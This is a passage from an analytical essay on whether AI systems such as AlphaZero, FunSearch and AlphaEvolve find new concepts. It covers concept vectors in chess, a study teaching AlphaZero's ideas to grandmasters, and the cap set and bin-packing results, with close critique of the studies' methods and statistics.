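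Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of the worse line, and T for the length of the lines. The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it tends to set most weights to zero, which is meant to exclude anything superfluous.

As printed, the formula has a trivial solution. If every weight is zero, both inner products are zero and the condition holds. A working version needs a margin, so suppose that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at every step. The following invented example has three activations and two steps:

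| Step | Preferred line z⁺ | Worse line z⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) meets both conditions, because its inner product with each difference is 1. Its L1 norm is 1.5. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also meets them, and its norm is 0.5. This is the smallest possible norm, because adding the two conditions gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so the first weight must be at least 0.5. The second and third activations are each higher along the preferred line at one step and higher along the worse line at the other, so the method drops them. It keeps the first activation, which is higher along the preferred line at both steps, but doesn't show what that activation means on the board.

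Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off after one or more moves. These extra comparisons make it less likely that the vector reflects noise or mixes several concepts. The team checked the method on human-labeled concepts and found that it recovered good vectors from little data.

Finding a vector that satisfies the conditions is not evidence that it represents a concept. For a layer with 16,384 activations, the vector has 16,384 adjustable weights, while lines from one search tree supply at most a few dozen conditions. Some vector will therefore nearly always satisfy them, whatever the reason for AlphaZero's choice. Evidence that a vector represents something useful and new has to come from how the researchers selected positions and filtered candidate vectors.

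### Choosing positions and testing teachability

The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, because these are more likely to be complex. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart in Elo, the usual chess rating system. Under the standard formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game, counting a draw as half a point, though the preprint gives 0.68. From AlphaZero's games, the researchers kept positions where the two versions' networks preferred different moves. In the preprint, 1,308 games yielded 3,974 such positions.

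A stronger version of AlphaZero can prefer a different move from a weaker one without having learned anything new. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave one move a probability of at least 85%, and the other two strongly preferred another. Many players today consider the two moves equally good. A change of preference between versions can be just as arbitrary, although the required gap between lines of play removes some of these cases.

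Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts by whether they were *teachable*. For each candidate vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

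This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student start with less than 20% agreement, so it does not mean that they tried and failed to teach all the removed concepts.

For the concepts the researchers kept, training on prototypes worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. The students had not seen the test prototypes before, so memorising the training positions cannot explain the gain.

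Students trained on prototypes also improved more in randomly chosen positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from unusually instructive examples rather than from the concept itself. The students had the same network design as their teacher and came from an earlier stage of the same training, which made them much easier to teach than humans.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

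A concept that AlphaZero learns late in training and that is teachable may still be familiar to every grandmaster. To look for concepts beyond human knowledge, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the *rank* of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. If one activation always equals the sum of two others, it adds nothing to the rank.

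| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the position itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (choice of move) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than human games in layer 19 and 3% higher in layer 23. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They searched these two layers because the difference suggested that AlphaZero's games might contain concepts missing from human ones. They rejected greater variety in AlphaZero's positions as the explanation because the rank of the input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

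The bishop pair shows why this check is not enough. Suppose a layer has one activation that equals 1 when a player has a dark-squared bishop, a second for a light-squared bishop, and a third for both. If one group's games contain only positions with a single bishop, the activations are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) and the rank is 2. If another group's games also contain positions with both bishops, those positions add (1, 1, 1) and raise the rank to 3. The input records only whether each bishop is present, so its rank is 2 for both groups. More varied positions can therefore raise the rank inside the network without raising it at the input.

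The players in the first group may also understand the bishop pair well and value it so highly that they always capture one of the opponent's bishops before the pair matters. Both groups' positions pass through the same network, so the calculation compares the games that people and AlphaZero played, and it reflects grandmasters' knowledge only through the positions they reached. If grandmasters had a concept that AlphaZero lacked, the network would have no activation for it and the rank would not reveal it.

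The ranks are also hard to translate into concepts. The higher rank in layer 19 implies that AlphaZero's games span at least 412 directions that the human games do not. But the layer holds 256 activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so a familiar pattern on an unusual square can add a direction. The human games may also have directions of their own. The two ranks for layer 19 add up to 16,126, less than the maximum of 16,384, so the two sets could have these ranks without sharing any directions.

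The rank comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games produce network states that human games do not, and a sensible way to choose which layers to search. But it is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack.

The last filter, the *novelty score*, applies a similar comparison to each concept vector. The researchers took k independent directions from each set of games and approximated v as well as possible by a weighted sum of them:

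novelty = ‖v − best approximation from human games‖² − ‖v − best approximation from AlphaZero's games‖²

A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

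The score has the same limitation as the rank comparison, since both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network. It also favors AlphaZero's games, because the concept vectors come from lines the program considered in those games. Many of the vectors would probably fit those games better even if the concepts were well known. A useful control would be to extract familiar concepts from the same games and count how many pass.

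### The assumptions behind a concept vector

Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require people to specify a concept's content in advance. But people did fix the form a concept could take, through three main assumptions.

The first assumption is that concepts are *linear*, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can detect them. Researchers have used probes to find many human concepts this way in several kinds of network, so it is a reasonable starting point. However, those were mostly concepts that people could already name, and machine-only concepts may not have the same form. The method will miss any that the network stores in a more complicated way.

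Schut and colleagues also assume that concepts are *sparse*, meaning they depend on few activations. In the probing work, McGrath and colleagues found that low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns. They suggested that the penalty on weights might be the cause, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and the relevant information may be spread over more activations. The search for new concepts could miss widely distributed ideas for the same reason.

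The method looks for a single concept to explain each plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. In one of their prototypes, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The optimisation returns one vector whether this plan reflects one unfamiliar concept or a combined judgement of the strength of the attack, Black's possible replies and the free space elsewhere.

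The researchers describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it. The method produces only a list of weights and a set of example positions. Schut and colleagues gave the examples to four leading grandmasters to test whether people could learn from them, and all four then solved a larger share of new puzzles than before.

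## What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four are current or former world champions in some form of chess. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn something beyond it.

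Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a position in which the player chose a move and summarised the reasoning behind it. The grandmasters then saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero chose. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, so the players had to learn from the examples alone.

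An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores were:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Last phase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

The researchers did not publish which player got which score. The preprint by Schut and colleagues lists the fourth grandmaster's score in the last phase as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

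### A gain of eleven puzzles

All four players improved. If each player had been as likely to do worse as to do better the second time, the chance of all four improving would have been at most one in sixteen.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, meaning that chance would typically shift the average by about that much. But the standard error must be at least 0.32, because no set of eight rises and two falls that adds up to eleven puzzles gives a smaller value. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, compared with about seven using the reported figure. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the reported figure suggests.

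Almost half of the gain came from the player who had solved nothing in the first phase. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, a difference that chance could easily produce. In an abstract on an Oxford research group's website, Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" and the result a proof of concept.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

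In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

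This small difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. Players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate reward such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing pieces. White has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

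A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one line, offers a pawn five moves later by pushing it from in front of White's own king. The sacrifice opens the position at a bad time for Black, but it breaks the common principles of keeping material and keeping the king safe.

The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term tactics for long-term goals, often by placing pieces better. They admit it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

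Teaching was less successful for a concept about giving up material to gain space for one's pieces to move. In the examples in Schut and colleagues' preprint, the grandmaster found a pawn push to g4 but missed one to a4, on the other side of the board. A player who had fully grasped the trade should be able to recognise it on either side. The researchers also found a statistical link between this concept and king safety, so a player who thought only about space and material may have missed part of it.

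### Other reasons for the improvement

No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so some of the gain may come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, but with about four puzzles per concept in each phase, the later ones could easily have been less difficult by chance. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking, which could have lowered some scores.

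The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could conclude that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles and that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do. That would help with new puzzles on any concept. The researchers respond that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. This is a reasonable argument that the players didn't improve just by searching harder, but even a player who always looks for such ideas can learn which kind AlphaZero tends to play. Similarly, the student networks improved in random positions after training on examples of a single concept.

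Because each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, the researchers could have run a simple check by including some of one player's puzzles in another player's last phase. If a player's scores had risen as much on the unstudied concepts as on the studied ones, the improvement would probably have come from learning AlphaZero's general style. A larger rise on the studied concepts would have been good evidence that the player had learned those concepts in particular. The main drawback would have been the extra time required of the players, since each puzzle needed long analysis.

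Another problem is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which can rise without any improvement in play. The researchers did not select puzzles in which AlphaZero's move was clearly better than every alternative, so a player could lose a point for a move that was nearly as good. They also marked an answer wrong if the player found the move for the wrong reasons. This guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the result depend on how someone judged the players' written explanations.

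The chess blogger who wrote the Lichess post makes a more basic objection, that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss one critical move in the calculation. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. The bishop move to g5 fits this objection well. Provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns is a standard idea, and *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives an ordinary reason for doing it here, which is that the pawn on h6 makes a later advance by Black less effective. The grandmaster may have considered the move but not seen the queen sacrifice that makes it so strong.

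Weaker calculation could well explain why the players missed moves in the first phase, but it doesn't explain their improvement well, because nobody becomes much better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. Unless the gain came from luck or easier puzzles, the players must have started to consider or trust different moves. Researchers could separate calculation from judgement by showing players the position after the queen sacrifice, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and asking who is better. A player who answered correctly both times would have been missing only the calculation.

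The team published all the puzzles it used with the grandmasters, so other researchers could run such tests. But they could not repeat the concept extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The players' individual answers are also private.

Outside chess, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment that did include a human-only comparison. It followed populations over several generations, and in some of them the first generation of learners learned from machine players. At the start, the two kinds of population did not differ significantly in how often people's moves matched the machine's. Over the next four generations, the odds of a match were about 2.4 times as high in the populations that had included machines. They were still about 1.9 times as high in the last generation, so the strategy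 survived being passed from person to person.

This makes it more plausible that the grandmasters learned something real from AlphaZero's examples. But one participant in the experiment discovered the best strategy independently, and that person's moves also matched the machine's unusually often. So people can learn a strategy from a machine even when a person could have found it alone.

### New concepts or different priorities

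The grandmasters' comments support the view that they could learn new ideas from AlphaZero. They called some of them "something new" and "not natural", and said one was hard to spot even after they had seen the solution. Despite a lifetime of studying chess, they missed three quarters of the puzzles at first.

The grandmasters could also describe much of each idea in familiar terms. The one who had missed the quiet queen move later explained that it stops an advance by Black's knight, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the coming sacrifice. That grandmaster found only the sacrifice unnatural. Schut and colleagues likewise write that the parts of the concept are known from other contexts, but that AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way.

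The researchers attribute the difference mainly to priorities. Human players learn which concepts matter in which kinds of position, and this affects what they look for. AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, puts less weight on material than they do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. On this account, a grandmaster and AlphaZero could have the same concepts and still choose different moves because they weigh them differently.

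Some of the disagreement may not reflect a gap in knowledge. AlphaZero learned to find the best move, whereas people play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. A grandmaster may have good reasons to avoid a theoretically correct queen sacrifice that requires twenty moves of precise play.

To see how a new concept relates to familiar ones, the team built a graph that links concepts when they are strongly related or often occur together. The concept behind the bishop and queen moves had two notable links:

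- **Space:** AlphaZero tends to use the concept when White has little space, and White tends to have more space afterwards.
- **Recapture:** the concept often occurs together with taking back material, perhaps because its plans win back later what they give up.

These links fit the idea that AlphaZero recombines known concepts, but they are weak evidence for it. All the named concepts in the graph came from people, so even a completely new concept could be explained only through its links to old ones. Recaptures are also so common in chess that a link to them is little help in understanding any particular plan.

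The first-phase scores are more informative. Three of the players solved 13 of their 40 puzzles before they had seen any of AlphaZero's solutions, and under the strict scoring rule they must also have given acceptable reasons. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the concepts lie wholly outside human knowledge. However, AlphaZero's ideas were not entirely new to top players by then. Kramnik had worked with the program for years, and a 2019 book, *Game Changer*, had analysed the plans it used most often.

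Schut and colleagues point out that a concept described in familiar words may still be new, since any description has to use existing words and a truly new concept may need a new term. This is a fair warning, because the colour argument in the domino puzzle also uses only familiar words. But people can state and reuse that argument, whereas nobody has stated what the bishop move and the queen move have in common in a way that would tell a player when to try such a plan.

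The study's findings are therefore better described as "different priorities". AlphaZero's ideas add no new pieces, moves or goals to chess, and the players could explain most of each plan in their own vocabulary. In Boden's terms this is combination, or exploration of a space that people had avoided because of human chess principles. Similarly, Go players changed their opinion of certain moves without needing new words for them.

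Still, a change of priorities can contain a new concept if a rule underlies it. A rule specifying in which positions material matters less than people think, and why, would add to chess theory, while the general claim that it matters less is only a correction. AlphaZero must distinguish such positions somehow, because it doesn't give up its queen in every game. The study doesn't establish whether AlphaZero does this with one compact idea or with thousands of small adjustments that no short rule could summarise.

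### Putting the ideas into words

Later research has tried to express such rules from chess engines in words, which the grandmaster study deliberately avoided, but none of it directly replicates that study. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a method for turning an engine's strategies into written advice meant to make players stronger, and reports that both people and language models found the descriptions useful. QUEEN, the system in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), chooses moves and explains them.

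A fluent explanation can be wrong or too vague to use, so researchers also need a way to score explanations. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. This is similar to one of the tests from the domino puzzle, which checks whether someone can reuse a concept. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when simply asked to explain a move, because they often described surface features of the board.

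The scores nearly tripled with a method called BinProp, which searches for properties that appear after one move but not after another. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4, though the engine Stockfish rated a push to c4 higher. BinProp explains the choice by what differs between the two continuations. Schut and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to find their concept vectors, but BinProp produces sentences that a player can read and dispute. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment.

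An idea can score well by carrying over to new positions even if people already knew it, so a high score is evidence of a good explanation, not of a discovery. Lomasov and colleagues also point out that the AlphaZero study considered only standard chess. The grandmaster-level network they examined fell towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Grandmasters who learned a general principle from AlphaZero should be able to use it in Chess960 too, but nobody has reported testing this.

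## FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch writes its results as short computer programs, which people can read, whereas AlphaZero's ideas were hard to put into words because researchers had only its activations and moves to work from. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. Its best-known results concern the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points a grid can hold without three of them on a line.

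### Four points out of nine

The cap set problem concerns points with n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. In two dimensions, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line. So do (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), because lines wrap around the edges of the grid. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line.

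The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Every coordinate is 0 or 1, so no three of the points can be all different in any coordinate, and three different points cannot agree in both coordinates.

Five points are always too many. Each row of the grid can hold at most two of them, so the rows must hold two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and one of them is the row itself. The other four points lie on the remaining three lines, so one of those lines contains two of them as well as the first point, for a total of three.

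Using only the values 0 and 1 gives a cap set of 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, but larger ones exist from three dimensions upwards. These are the largest known sizes, from *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) and Holden (2026), in *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹*:

| Dimensions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before FunSearch | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 | 1,082 |
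| November 2026 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 | 1,104 |

Mathematicians have proved that the largest known cap sets in up to six dimensions are the largest possible. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, which form far too many possible sets to check.

### How FunSearch works

A person first writes the *skeleton*, which is most of a program. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The only missing part is the *priority function*, which takes a point and returns a number. A bad priority function gives a small cap set, but never an invalid one.

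The first priority function gives every point the same number. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it selects exactly the points without a 2. Any point with a 2 lies on a line with two earlier points, one with 0s in place of its 2s and the other with 1s. In eight dimensions, the search therefore starts from a score of 2⁸ = 256.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop that improves on this start:

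1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short programs, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
2. A language model writes a third version. The team used Codey, a Google model trained further on computer code.
3. An evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards programs that fail or take too long.
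4. FunSearch stores the rest in one of ten separate populations, or "islands". Every four hours it empties the five worst islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one.

FunSearch uses *evolutionary program search*, in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator selects which ones to keep. The programs are divided into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of program. A typical experiment generated at least a million programs.

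Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model makes little use of the problem's context and mainly supplies varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their experiments mostly support this view. When they replaced the model with random changes to the code, the search did clearly worse and was still stuck after 50 million programs. The random changes still did better than the team had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematical study that used FunSearch for about $10 in model fees, found no improvement from larger models.

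Chen and Jiang (2026) write more dramatically in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that FunSearch solved the cap set problem by connecting distant fields such as information theory and algorithm design. The problem remains open, and nothing in the developers' own account of FunSearch supports the claim about distant fields.

### A rule for packing bins

The team also used FunSearch on a practical problem, *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before it sees the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin that will have the least space left.

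FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the bins. One evolved function gives a bin 4 points if the item would leave at most 2 units of space. The score falls to 0.9 when 8 or 9 units would remain, then rises to 0.99 above 21 units. If an item would leave 9 units in one bin and 40 in another, best fit chooses the first, but the new rule chooses the second because few later items would fit into a gap of 9.

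On the largest of four standard test sets, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more. On simulated data with 100,000 items, another evolved rule reduced the excess from 3.79% to 0.03%.

A person can easily learn the idea, which is to fill a bin almost completely or leave a useful amount of room. The exact thresholds are less instructive because they probably suit the item sizes in the test data. The rules also worked on larger problems of the same kind, but *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* warns that programs evolved on particular instances usually generalise poorly.

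### 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached this size. The skeleton could in principle produce any cap set, because for each one there is a priority function that gives its members a high number and all other points a low one. But the skeleton could output only sets of points, so it could not produce, for example, a proof that 512 is the maximum.

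The team studied the program and the order in which it added the points. None of the first 128 points had a coordinate equal to 0, and the code compared coordinates in mirrored positions. From this the team worked out that the first 128 were exactly the points without a 0 for which at least two of three mirrored pairs match. They eventually described all 512 points by such rules and noticed a strong resemblance to the *Hill cap*, the classical set of 112 points in six dimensions.

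Three years later, Holden explained the resemblance with a construction called a reflection lift. It starts from a cap set and two coordinates in which swapping the 1s and 2s leaves the set unchanged. The lift replaces these two coordinates with four. Each point with 0 in both coordinates gives eight new points, and every other point gives four on average. The Hill cap has 16 points of the first kind and 96 of the second, so the lift produces a set of 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512 points, which is FunSearch's set after a change of coordinates.

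The same lift turns the 236-point set in seven dimensions into 1,104 points in nine, where FunSearch had only matched the old record of 1,082. The lift can therefore be reused in a way that the list of 512 points could not. FunSearch found that 512-point set, and the idea that explains and extends it came later. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explore constructions, write code and prepare the paper, so a newer AI system may have contributed to that idea.

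### Building large sets from small ones

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. If A and B are cap sets, joining the coordinates of every point in A to those of every point in B gives a new cap set whose size is the product of their sizes. Combining copies of the Hill cap this way multiplies the size by 112 for every six dimensions, or by 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 per dimension. The *growth rate* is the largest factor per dimension that cap sets can approach, and it is at most about 2.756.

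The 512-point set gives a lower bound on the growth rate of only 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, which is less than the Hill cap gives. To improve this bound, the team used a reduction that Yves Edel published in 2004 and Fred Tyrrell developed further.

The reduction uses three small cap sets, labelled 0, 1 and 2, and a collection of recipes. The recipe (0, 2, 1), for example, takes the first block of coordinates from set 0, the second from set 2 and the third from set 1. Each recipe gives a cap set, but points from different recipes might form a line. The small sets prevent this if, in at least one block, the three points come from three different sets, or two come from set 0 and the third from another set.

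An *admissible set* is a collection of recipes that always has such a block:

- Every recipe has the same number of non-zero labels, and no two have their zeros in exactly the same places.
- Any three different recipes have a position where their labels are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2.

The first condition rules out a line through two points from one recipe and one from another, because in some position the first recipe has a 0 and the other does not. The second rules out a line through points from three different recipes. A single admissible set therefore gives large cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions, and a computer can search for recipes instead of points.

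Tyrrell raised Edel's bound from about 2.2173 to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell calculated that the usual six-dimensional building blocks could give at most about 2.233, even if every hoped-for admissible set existed, and did not expect computer search alone to increase the bound significantly.

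### The symmetry in the program

Given a skeleton for admissible sets, FunSearch found a complete set of recipes with twelve positions and seven non-zero labels, which raised the bound to 2.2184. A complete set has one recipe for each of the 792 ways to place the zeros, the most that the first condition allows. The team then tried to understand the program and, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, also had FunSearch evolve it further for readability. They changed the score to penalise functions that gave high priority to recipes the skeleton then had to reject, hoping that a closer description of the set would be easier to read.

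The new program made a pattern easier to see. It treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and rotating the labels within a group did not change a recipe's priority. The team checked the finished set and found that it had the same symmetry. The priorities alone did not guarantee this, because the skeleton might have accepted one recipe and rejected its rotation.

The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to build only those. Each group of three labels then had seven usable patterns, counting rotations as the same, instead of 27. For 24 positions, this reduced the number of possible recipes from 3²⁴, about 282 billion, to 7⁸, about 5.8 million. In this smaller search space, FunSearch found a complete set of 3,003 recipes with 15 positions and an incomplete set of 237,984 with 24. The incomplete set raised the bound to 2.2202.

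The symmetry was in the program before anyone noticed it, but whether it was the machine's concept depends on how strictly one defines "concept". Chance does not explain the symmetry well, because fewer than 1% of complete twelve-position sets have it and all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this happened because symmetric sets need shorter programs, which FunSearch favours, and because a model trained on human code tends to write regular code.

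But people defined a symmetric set, asked whether others existed and changed FunSearch's skeleton, none of which FunSearch could do itself. They turned the striking example it had produced into a concept that they could state and use.

The concept meets the reach condition that Cao and Yang set for a real extension. FunSearch failed to find a complete set with 15 positions using the original skeleton, but succeeded in two of five runs using the symmetric one. *X-evolve* (2025), another search method based on language models, reused the symmetry for 27 positions and raised the bound to 2.2203. This is a small frame change. Rotation is a familiar idea and mathematicians often impose a symmetry to shrink a search, so the new part was knowing which symmetry to impose here.

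### Which records still stand

The 512-point set remains the largest known in eight dimensions, but the growth-rate record has been broken. After *X-evolve*, Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175. Lu (2026) then proved a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu's improvement over FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement over Tyrrell's.

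Lu got further by dropping the earlier constructions' requirement that every building block be a cap set itself. Lu allows blocks that contain lines and uses other rules to keep lines out of the final set. FunSearch could not have made this change, because its skeleton fixed what counted as a valid recipe. Lu's construction still uses FunSearch's result, since it builds the blocks from FunSearch's 512-point set by deleting one coordinate.

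Other mathematicians changed the skeleton or the question. *Greedy capsets* (2025) starts with every point and repeatedly removes one that lies on the most remaining lines. This always leaves 2ⁿ points, no more than FunSearch's starting function, but the paper describes exactly which sets can result. In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved that repeating any one cap set as a product never reaches the best growth rate. Their construction improves the 2.2203 record only in the 452nd decimal place. An evaluator that ranks results by size would give this improvement almost no value, although the proof settles a question about every cap set.

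FunSearch is therefore a clear case of exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. People chose the problem, wrote the skeleton, defined the score and supplied the reduction to admissible sets. The method also needs a fast evaluator that rewards partial progress, so its developers excluded the search for proofs. FunSearch's advantage over AlphaZero as a source of concepts is that people could read its output, and within one project they found an idea in it and used it.

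AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, removed some of FunSearch's restrictions. It can write programs in any language, according to *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025), but more freedom did not always help. In one related problem, the goal is to find a large region of a square with wrap-around edges, such that its points can be removed one by one without ever removing the midpoint of two that remain. AlphaEvolve found many regions with an area of about 7/24, or 0.2917, matching the known record. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, later found one with an area of 0.2943 by removing points in a different order. They also found a way to build regions in higher dimensions that does better than taking products.

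## AlphaEvolve, from matrix multiplication to 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses the same kind of evolutionary program search as FunSearch. The computer scientist Ernest Davis calls its technical extensions significant. They remove several limits people had set for FunSearch, so AlphaEvolve's results help show whether a freer search finds new ideas or mainly better numerical results.

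### Evolving a search procedure

AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines inside a fixed skeleton (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies the code that scores the results. Using several scores often helped, even when the team cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples.

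The prompts also contain more information, such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions, and it benefits from stronger language models. In tests on matrix multiplication, results got worse when the team used only a small model, let AlphaEvolve change only one part of the program, or removed the evolutionary loop.

For mathematics, the most important addition is that the evolved program can be a search procedure. The program receives the best object found so far and a time limit, for example 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to a language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. The procedures that score best tend to be ones that make large improvements early in a run and ones that refine a nearly finished object later. People can study the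 final object, but the chain of procedures that produced it is hard to interpret.

Evolved programs can also be short and readable. Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to choose which machine in a data centre should run a new job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the evolved rule gives the machine this score:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

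A machine scores −2.4 if the job takes 20% of both resources, and −4.75 if it takes 10% of one and 40% of the other. The first machine scores higher because the job uses up both resources at the same rate, so neither is left idle when the other runs out. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. As with FunSearch's rules for packing bins, a person can learn the idea from the formula.

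### Strassen's seven products

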